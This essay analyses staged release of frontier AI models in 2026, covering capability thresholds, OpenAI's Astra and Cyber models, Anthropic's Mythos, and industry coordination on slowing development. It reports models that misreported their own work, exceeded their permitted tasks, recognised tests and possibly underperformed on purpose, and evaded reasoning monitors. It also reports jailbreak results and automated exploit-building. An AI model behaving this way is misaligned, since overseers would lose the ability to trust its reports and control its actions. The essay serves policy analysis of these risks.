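| The strongest version | How people use and misuse a weaker model of the same kind | Misuse that needs the stronger model | It can withdraw a hosted model, but not published weights |
| Most users | How the model handles real work | Use by people the developer hasn't checked | It can close accounts, but not recall what users have made |
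| Some functions | Which functions people ask for and how they use the rest | Harm that depends on the missing function | It can switch a function off again |
| Lighter safeguards | How often strict safeguards block legitimate work | Dangerous help to the general public | It can tighten the settings or remove a user from the programme |

A developer learns from releasing a weaker version first only if the stronger one behaves much like it. The first version also has to be weaker in the ability that matters, which a lower price doesn't guarantee. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports on GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of two models that OpenAI released in November. Sol costs a quarter as much per token as the flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra. In OpenAI's test of attacks on recent flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, Sol succeeded in 50.5% of attempts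 and Astra in 53.5%. Releasing Sol first would have given the public nearly all of this ability. When a new model is only slightly stronger than the last public one, the old model has already served as the weaker version.

Limiting the number of users helps most when the developer checks each one. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to some cybersecurity customers on 3 September 2026 and planned to add other paying customers later, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. People on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan got no access. Excluding them leaves fewer users to monitor, but a subscription is poor vetting because a criminal can buy one.

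A developer can withhold a function by disconnecting a tool or by training the model to refuse. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that at launch the public version of Astra would review code for weaknesses but would not write exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack a system. Refusal is less reliable than disconnecting a tool, because a user may get past a refusal by rewording the request but can't reconnect a tool that way. However, disconnecting a tool doesn't remove the model's dangerous knowledge.

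Giving vetted users lighter safeguards makes sense where attackers and defenders need the same knowledge. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) announced tiered access for people who work on cyber defence, and acknowledged that the company was still working out where to set the limits on access. By autumn 2026, its Daybreak programme had a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks, such as penetration tests, in which a client pays experts to break into its own systems. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports a test of remote attacks in which GPT-6 Cyber, offered only in the Red tier, completed 95% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra with Blue permissions refused all of them. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a broader range of security questions from accounts it considers risky than from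 ordinary users.

### GPT-2 and the gradient of release

OpenAI used the weaker-version method to release GPT-2 in 2019. It published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February. In May it published a version with 355 million parameters, along with text samples from all four sizes, so that researchers could train software to recognise machine-written text and study the model's biases. It released the 774-million version in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

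OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. Between releases, it looked for signs of misuse and worked with outside researchers. A group at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news articles generated by the model. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

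The credibility scores were evidence about whether to continue the release, and OpenAI could not have collected them without building models of several sizes. The absence of misuse is harder to interpret. GPT-2 may have been too weak to interest anyone with bad intentions, or OpenAI may have missed the misuse, because people who download weights don't have to report how they use them.

Critics thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused the company of spreading hype and fear while making its work impossible to reproduce. The restriction also stopped working more than two months before OpenAI lifted it. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduates of Brown University, published their own copy of the full-size model for anyone to download. They had trained it with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

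Irene Solaiman led OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release and later moved to Hugging Face. Her 2023 paper, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, places staged release on a scale of six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access through a website, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Each step towards openness lets outsiders study a system more thoroughly but reduces the developer's control over its use. People had tended to call models either open or closed, and her scale added the levels in between. A single scale fits the releases of 2026 less well, because one model can now occupy several positions at once. For example, a member of the public and a Daybreak customer may get different answers from GPT-6 Astra through the same interface.

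### Capability thresholds and the decision to release

Someone has to decide between stages whether to continue. Companies use capability thresholds to make part of that decision before they have a finished model they want to sell.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to contribute to AI research. To qualify, a danger has to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm has to be either instantaneous or impossible to repair. A model's skill at persuasion would not trigger a threshold. OpenAI deals with persuasion mainly by restricting political campaigning and investigating misuse.

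Each kind of ability has two levels. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier and needs adequate safeguards before release. A "Critical" model could open new routes and needs such safeguards during development too. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can build working remote attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy break-ins at companies or industrial sites. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

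OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, explains how it judges whether a model has reached a capability threshold. The severe harms the framework covers include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI runs automated tests first. A low score can help rule out that the model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has, so experts then examine the model directly. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out.

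GPT-6 Astra went through these steps. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, but those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public only between June and August 2026. In a separate assessment, experts tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both from previously unknown flaws. OpenAI based the Critical rating on all these results.

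OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work. It can recommend release, more testing or stronger protection, but the company's leadership decides. OpenAI also has to document why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. For Astra, OpenAI promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations, which have no vote on the release, to test the model's cyber abilities beforehand, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

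If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures reduce it. A Critical rating doesn't stop a release by itself, and Astra's rollout began two days after OpenAI announced its rating. The decision depends on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Neither document sets a numerical threshold for this. That leaves room for judgement, which a company needs when every model fails in new ways, but makes it hard for an outsider to show that the company has broken its own rule.

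OpenAI may also loosen this rule if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0, in force since February 2026, relies on published risk reports and a roadmap of planned safety work. In this version, Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to pause development whenever adequate safeguards were missing, and it no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. Both companies therefore take their rivals into account, so the least careful developer can lower the standard for the others. Anthropic's pause on new general releases in November went beyond its commitments under this version.

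### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations on 7 April 2026 under Project Glasswing, a programme for securing widely used software. At the launch, it said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, but a suspension interrupted that release later in the month.

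Nine weeks is a reasonable time to repair a browser but a short time to repair software in hospitals or factories, where owners may update it once a year. Anthropic did not have to rely on the delay alone, because it still gave different users different permissions afterwards. Glasswing gives vetted users abilities that Anthropic's public models may block, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

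The count of thousands came from Anthropic itself. A developer can't publish details of a flaw until it is fixed, so outsiders have to take much of such a claim on trust when it attracts the most attention.

### From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. In its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still got past Astra's refusals, OpenAI adds filters and monitoring. If the monitor for unauthorised actions interrupts a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be asked to review the action. For API customers, the task stops. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

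OpenAI released Astra even though it was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that Astra evaded monitors mostly when testers told it to, and that it broke restrictions less often overall. A model can therefore pass OpenAI's review even if it has become worse on a measure that matters for detecting future failures.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but announced on 28 September that it would not, because of safety concerns. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. According to Mint's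 *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Astra was not the model that had got online during training eight days earlier.

The fault seems to have come partly from an improvement. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to stop before finishing a task. The same persistence can lead an agent to continue past a limit where it should have stopped to ask. OpenAI kept working on the underlying model and said it would look for the cause of the regression.

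GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. In the system card passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI compares the model with GPT-6 Astra, not with the shelved GPT-6.1. The table therefore combines separate statements about the three models.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Released from 3 September | Shelved on 28 September | Released on 17 November |
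| Staying within limits | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol | Below OpenAI's standard | Similar to GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests |
| Reporting its own work | Baseline for the later models | More deceptive than its predecessor | Leaves out known obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra |
| Lighter cyber safeguards | Small group of testers, then Daybreak Blue | Never offered | Approved Daybreak Red users only at launch |

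The clearest changes were to the system around the model. By November, OpenAI was training frontier models offline, had built an emergency stop system called Control Room, and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Infobae also reports that in early tests both GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, and that OpenAI adjusted their refusals in response. OpenAI also tightened the public cyber restrictions on the new models so far that they were less useful than Astra for permitted security work.

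It is less clear how much the model itself had improved. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model reported its work badly, and GPT-6.2 Astra still left out obstacles more often than the September model. Leaving out an obstacle may be much less serious than giving a false account of what the model did, in which case OpenAI had fixed the worst of the problem. But OpenAI may also have accepted in November some of the poor reporting that led it to hold back a model in September. The published comparisons aren't enough to settle this, and OpenAI says it is still investigating the omissions.

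thezvi is more pessimistic. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning in some of them. In his view, similar scores on less trustworthy tests mean that developers are losing ground. He also points to the biology results, where one outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, another, SecureBio, found a mixture of gains and losses, and two experts thought the model weak at devising threats. He suspects that it recognised the tests and underperformed. Different methods could also produce such a spread, so the suspicion remains unproven, but a capability threshold can't do its job if a model can score below it at will.

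GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to the public at the High level for self-improvement. The company's analysis of that danger includes the possibility that a research model alters evaluation code or gives researchers misleading accounts of experiments. Either would damage the evidence for every later release decision, so accurate reporting matters much more in a research model than it did in a chatbot. Outside checks may help, and ITPro reports that Transluce, one of the four organisations working inside OpenAI since November, will look for gaps in the company's alignment evaluations after training.

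### GPT-6 Cyber and vetted access

On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained to find security flaws, show how attackers could use them and help repair them. Only selected Daybreak Red customers got it at first. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to the whole Red tier the same day and said the other approved Red customers would get GPT-6 Cyber over the following weeks.

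OpenAI had already used the model on Linux, the operating system that runs Android phones and much of the world's cloud infrastructure. In mid-October, AI agents searched the kernel, the core of the system, for flaws that would let an ordinary user take full control of a computer. They chose about 7% of the code to audit. Other agents then tried to reproduce each suspected flaw on isolated virtual machines and build a working exploit. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) gives most of the counts in the table, and the last two rows come from The Indian Express.

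| Result of the Linux search | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws that agents could reproduce | 1,724 |
| Working exploits that gave full control | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |
| Previously unknown flaws among the 948 | 588 |
| Critical findings disclosed to maintainers with proposed repairs | 304 |

The whole run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws. At that price, a criminal group with the same model could afford its own search, which is a good argument for restricting access.

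In an early run, the agents reported 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had used an unknown flaw instead of the one the agent was supposed to test. OpenAI then added an independent check, and people now review every exploit and repair before it goes to the maintainers.

The figure of 588 unknown flaws depends on when and how OpenAI counted. By the end of the ten-day scan and review, the kernel's maintainers had repaired 61 of the flaws, repairs for 43 more were in preparation, and people were publicly reporting and discussing another 299. That makes 403 known flaws, while OpenAI's count implies only 360, possibly because the two counts used different cut-off dates or definitions. Whatever the reason, other people were finding many of the same flaws without access to GPT-6 Cyber.

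Finding flaws is also easier than repairing them. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a claim that owners had patched all the flaws OpenAI announced. This contradicts other accounts, in which OpenAI had sent hundreds of Linux reports, starting with the most serious, and was still working through the rest. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote on 8 November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". It also cites less encouraging figures from Google's threat intelligence group. Monthly disclosures of flaws had more than doubled since January, and the number of flaws that attackers were using had risen similarly.

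The evidence from Firefox is better because it doesn't come only from OpenAI. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated 81 of the new flaws as high severity and has released fixes for many of them. Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, confirmed that the model had found serious problems even after Mozilla had hardened the browser with several generations of frontier models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Mozilla also uses GPT-6 Cyber, so it isn't wholly disinterested, but it has little reason to overstate the weaknesses of its own product. Grinstead's account also suggests that a head start gives defenders only limited protection, because they can use it to fix the flaws one model finds, but the next model may find more.

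OpenAI's own researchers made the Linux and Firefox discoveries, so these results support using a powerful model for defence before releasing it widely, but show less about what the vetted customers achieved. Dragos, an outside company that protects industrial systems, tested Daybreak Red models on a mock power plant, where GPT-6 Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in engineering software. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI refined its safeguards after the test.

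Vetting can fail if a customer is dishonest or someone steals the customer's password. OpenAI therefore accepts requests through the programming interface only from approved networks by default, adds protection against stolen credentials and checks whether the user has permission for the model's actions. The model also has to respect those limits. In a test with a tempting target outside the permitted task, GPT-6 Cyber went beyond that task in 0.07% of runs without special instructions, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. The low rate may partly reflect practice at recognising one particular temptation, because OpenAI had trained the model on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, which this test appears to resemble.

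### Scarcity and marketing

A restricted release also advertises the model. When a company says a product is too powerful for the public, it makes a claim about quality that few people can check, and customers may want the product more because they can't have it. Critics of GPT-2 made this complaint in 2019. TechRadar repeated it in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, when OpenAI published its Linux results shortly before launching GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's report credited an unnamed "upcoming cyber model", and TechRadar said the report read like guerrilla marketing, though it added that nobody should ignore the results.

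Some of the presentation supports that reading. OpenAI gave the 948 Linux exploits a hypothetical value of $18.9 million to $66.3 million by multiplying their number by hacking contest prizes of $20,000 and $70,000, although no contest would pay the same prize 948 times. The company also had a lot at stake commercially. Bloomberg (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

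But marketing doesn't explain everything OpenAI did. It cancelled the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which drew attention to deceptive behaviour in its flagship line and was poor advertising for an agent that businesses are supposed to trust with their work. It also made GPT-6.2 less useful for legitimate security work. Restrictions that work against the company's commercial interests are better evidence of caution than an announcement of dangerous abilities. A company can also use a model's dangers to promote it when those dangers are real, and Mozilla's repairs are useful whatever OpenAI's motives were.

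Much of the case for staging still depends on developers' own claims. OpenAI ran the tests behind its figures for refusals and out-of-scope attacks, and only OpenAI knows how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. Nobody can directly observe the attacks that a restriction prevented. Some researchers also told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave defenders worse equipped than attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards. A developer could address some of these doubts by stating publicly before each stage which test results would stop it from going further, and by reporting afterwards how many vetted users it had removed and why.

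## What does holding a model back cost users and competitors?

When a developer holds a model back, users get its benefits later, organisations outside the first release group lack a tool that others already have, and the developer gains influence over who can compete. Reporters have documented the unequal access, but most claims about the resulting harm are still assertions. The protection from holding a model back is temporary. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months on current estimates, so a company that waits alone can't gain much more time than that.

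### Benefits that arrive later

During a delay, users lose whatever added benefit the new model would give them over the one they already have. Suppose the new model would save a million people one more hour a week each, and their time is worth $25 an hour. A four-week delay would then cost them $100 million, the same as the monthly benefit in the earlier example of when a delay is worthwhile. The real figure is hard to estimate because few people can compare their work with both models until the new one is released.

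Some of the delays in 2026 were short. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that in June OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol first to customers the US government had cleared, and hoped to open it to everyone within weeks.

Losing a model after its release is more disruptive than waiting for it to be released. On 12 June, three days after Claude Fable 5 came out, the US government blocked foreign access to it and to Mythos 5, and Anthropic cut off all customers, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The suspension lasted several weeks, Fortune (2026) reports. Customers could still use weaker Claude models, but anyone who had built something on Fable 5 had to change it or wait.

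The claims about medicine are much larger and less certain. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If this forecast is right, even a short delay could lead to many deaths, but keeping a model from the public delays a cure only if medical researchers can't use it in the meantime. Some scientific benefits arrive without a release. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in number theory.

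### Who got Mythos Preview and who did not

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of mainly American companies in April 2026. The European Commission tried for weeks to get access and failed, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Politico contacted eight cyber agencies in continental Europe, and Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic's Spooky AI Party* describes their frustration. Britain's AISI, by contrast, tested the model and published an assessment, and the country's AI minister said the institute had already acted on its findings, The Decoder reports.

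Anthropic didn't make all of these decisions alone. TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the US administration cited security concerns in opposing the company's plan to add about 70 organisations. Anthropic also reportedly told the Commission that it would need American permission first. The company had been discussing access with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, only days before the June order, according to The Next Web (2026). Accounts differ on whether anyone else in the EU had the model by then. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, kept access to Mythos Preview after the order.

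These reports are good evidence of unequal access, but they don't connect any successful attack to an organisation's lack of access. European officials did have less information, because an agency that can't test a model has to judge its danger from the developer's account or another country's tests.

The June order also prompted renewed European calls for "sovereign AI", meaning models, data and computing infrastructure under a country's own control (Fortune, 2026). If governments respond by funding their own frontier models, one country's restrictions could eventually lead to more developers, some of whom may be less careful.

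### Small security teams

OpenAI publicly opposed narrow access in the same month that Anthropic launched its preview. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) rejects both unrestricted release and confining cyber abilities to "a small number of selected organizations". It argues that attackers will not wait, that criminals already get useful help from mid-tier models, and that advanced cyber abilities will almost certainly spread around the world. OpenAI therefore wants to quickly equip trusted defenders at every level, with stricter vetting and monitoring for more powerful or more permissive models.

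Anthropic wanted a small first group to fix software flaws before the model spread more widely, according to The Parliament Magazine. A few software makers can protect many people this way, because when one fixes a flaw in its browser, everyone who installs the update benefits, including a hospital that has never used the model. A small group is also easier to vet and monitor.

This works less well for weaknesses specific to one organisation, such as a badly configured network or an old machine whose maker no longer issues updates. The hospital has to find those itself or pay someone to do it. OpenAI lists ageing systems and inconsistent patching among the weaknesses defenders already face.

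Wider access would not automatically help the smallest defenders either. OpenAI acknowledges that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities lack the capacity to run frontier cyber models. It planned to reach them through security contractors, large vendors and programmes backed by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Part of their disadvantage comes from a shortage of staff, which no release decision can fix. OpenAI's plan includes no figures for how much worse protected they are without the model, so the size of this harm has not been shown.

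The companies have since differed less in practice than in their arguments. OpenAI at first gave GPT-6 Cyber to only some of its vetted customers, while Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public nine weeks after the preview began. The remaining dispute is mostly about how fast to expand the first group of users and who should be in it.

### Choosing customers and testers

A developer that chooses its first users can also give them a commercial advantage. A software company with early access can find flaws in its products before competitors can find flaws in theirs. *The “Safety” Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, relays an argument from the publication ProMarket that Anthropic's Project Glasswing could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. The newsletter adds that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence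 when a competitor's model passes it. This shows that developers have an opportunity and a motive to exclude rivals, but not that any has done so.

Choosing the evaluators creates a similar conflict of interest. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article, points to connections between Anthropic and METR, whose work Amodei recommends. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but it has received support from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator that depends on a developer for future contracts has a reason to avoid offending it, though none of this is evidence that anyone softened a finding. A smaller competitor could reasonably ask for testers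 whom its rivals did not choose.

### How long one company's restraint lasts

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months. In July, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Anthropic began withholding Mythos Preview from the public on 7 April, so a comparable open-weight model would arrive between about August and November. After that, attackers could run a similar model without a developer's safeguards, whether or not Anthropic had released Mythos Preview.

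These dates are projections from an average lag, not the release dates of actual models. For one historical comparison, outsiders published their copy of the full-size GPT-2 model six months after OpenAI began withholding it.

The lag limits how long a delay can be worthwhile. Let G be the number of months until a comparable open model appears. Beyond G, further waiting prevents very little misuse, because people who want to misuse such a model can use the open one. The sensible limit is therefore

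longest useful delay = the smaller of (p0 − pT) × L / B and G

The expression before G is the earlier rule solved for the number of months. The table applies the limit to three of the earlier illustrative cases.

| Case | Earlier rule alone | Open model after 4 months | Open model after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Risk without delay is 4% instead of 2% | 7 months | 4 months | 7 months |
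| Loss is $200 billion instead of $20 billion | 30 months | 4 months | 7 months |

The bottom row shows the main problem. A larger possible loss justifies a longer wait but doesn't delay the arrival of an open model, so one company's restraint falls furthest short of the justified wait when the danger is greatest.

This limit concerns misuse. If a model tends to take unauthorised actions, its developer still has a good reason to hold it back after a comparable open model appears, because the open model's release doesn't change how the developer's own model behaves.

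The estimates also measure the lag between published models, and a withheld model may be further ahead. Rivals can't train on a withheld model's answers, which may lengthen the lag. On the other hand, a company has its model for some time before announcing it, and competitors learn from the announcement what is possible. Either effect could move the August date by months.

Amodei's estimate is slightly different. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he thinks that only a few months usually separate the leading US developers, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six months to a year. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so his range suggests that the open-weight lag could exceed four months, although he may be counting unreleased models.

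Other closed developers can catch up sooner. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, 80 days after Anthropic began its restricted release of Mythos, and described Sol as "competitive with" Mythos on an important cybersecurity test. OpenAI restricted Sol too, at the government's request. If it had released Sol without restrictions or strong safeguards, Anthropic's caution would have delayed wide access to comparable cyber capabilities by less than three months.

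### Why it is hard to wait alone

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a new model and must decide whether to wait for better safeguards. In the table, A's payoff comes first and B's second. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A releases** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each developer prefers that both wait, since neither falls behind and both avoid the risk of an accident. A developer that waits alone loses customers and still faces the danger from the other's model.

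A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to wait. If A puts that probability at q, waiting is worth 3q to A on average, and releasing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Waiting is better only when q is more than one half. Two developers who would both rather wait may therefore both release because neither is confident enough that the other will wait.

Trust no longer helps if the payoff for releasing alone is large enough. If that payoff rises from 2 to 4, releasing is worth 1 + 3q, which is always more than the 3q from holding back. Each developer then releases regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both get 1 instead of 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the comparison Axios makes in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A reliable way to check on each other might be enough when the payoff is 2, but when it is 4 the developers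 also need a penalty for breaking the agreement.

Real competitors are not equally strong. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of AI competition by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The model includes the gap between two competitors, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and doubt about whether the prize exists. Under some conditions, the leader pauses while the follower races to overtake it. Greater fear of a catastrophe stops the follower from racing, but having fewer chips does not. The commentary uses this result to criticize Amodei, who wants to restrict China's supply of chips but says little about sharing information on incidents with Beijing. The result depends on the model's assumptions, and a real shortage of chips could still slow a follower down.

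In July, senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Financial Express' *AI antitrust lawsuit* (2026). Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Anthropic announced its pause on new general releases 12 days later. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" in such a close race. A delay of that length would use up half of a three-month lead.

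Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The passage gives no amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much the company has given up by being cautious. thezvi thinks Anthropic has sometimes accepted a short-term cost to do the right thing and sometimes has not.

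### Proposals for common limits

On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the speed of progress, with an antitrust waiver to let them discuss those limits. He also wanted independent evaluators inside every frontier developer, and talks with China that could begin with a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and go as far as a full pause. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not want to take part in a joint slowdown, and Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, doubts that such fierce competitors would form a cartel.

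OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to define a common limit on 22 November. It would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token of a text. If p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Under Pachocki's plan, developers would promise not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied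 to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

A numerical limit is easier to compare than a general promise to be careful, but developers would have to measure perplexity the same way on the same text, and somebody would have to verify the results. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it any better at predicting ordinary text, so the "other measurements" would matter a great deal. According to do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply.

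Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that by 30 November Amodei was asking for laws under which regulators would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its new frontier models. Like Pachocki, Amodei did not specify the threshold values.

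Any such limit needs a way to detect violations. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count missiles under the Cold War arms treaties, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could help, but only where a company or government lets them in.

Some critics consider pacing too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants a law banning AI too powerful for humans to control, rather than just a slowdown.

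### Collusion and entrenchment

Six days after Amodei's September essay, four paying users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow development. They argue that less competition reduces what subscribers get for their money. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on speed would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

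The plaintiffs don't object if a company slows down on its own. Slowing down alone is legally simpler, but in the two-developer example it leaves a careful company worst off. The plaintiffs suggest that the companies ask the government for safety rules or a specific exemption instead. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

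Companies that agree to slow development together face legal risk even if their motives are good. The American law firm Holland & Knight explains in *AI Pacing Agreements* that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Rules that a government imposes on every frontier developer would avoid much of this problem, because the companies would not be making a private deal.

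Another objection is that government rules protect the companies already at the top. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that large developers can afford large legal teams and will shape the rules to keep others out. The American Conservative makes a similar argument about the cost of compliance for new companies.

Anthropic's answer is to exempt small companies. In June it proposed rules only for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Start-ups disagree that revenue limits like these spare them the extra burden, Lawfare reports. Both claims are hard to test until such rules have been in force for some time.

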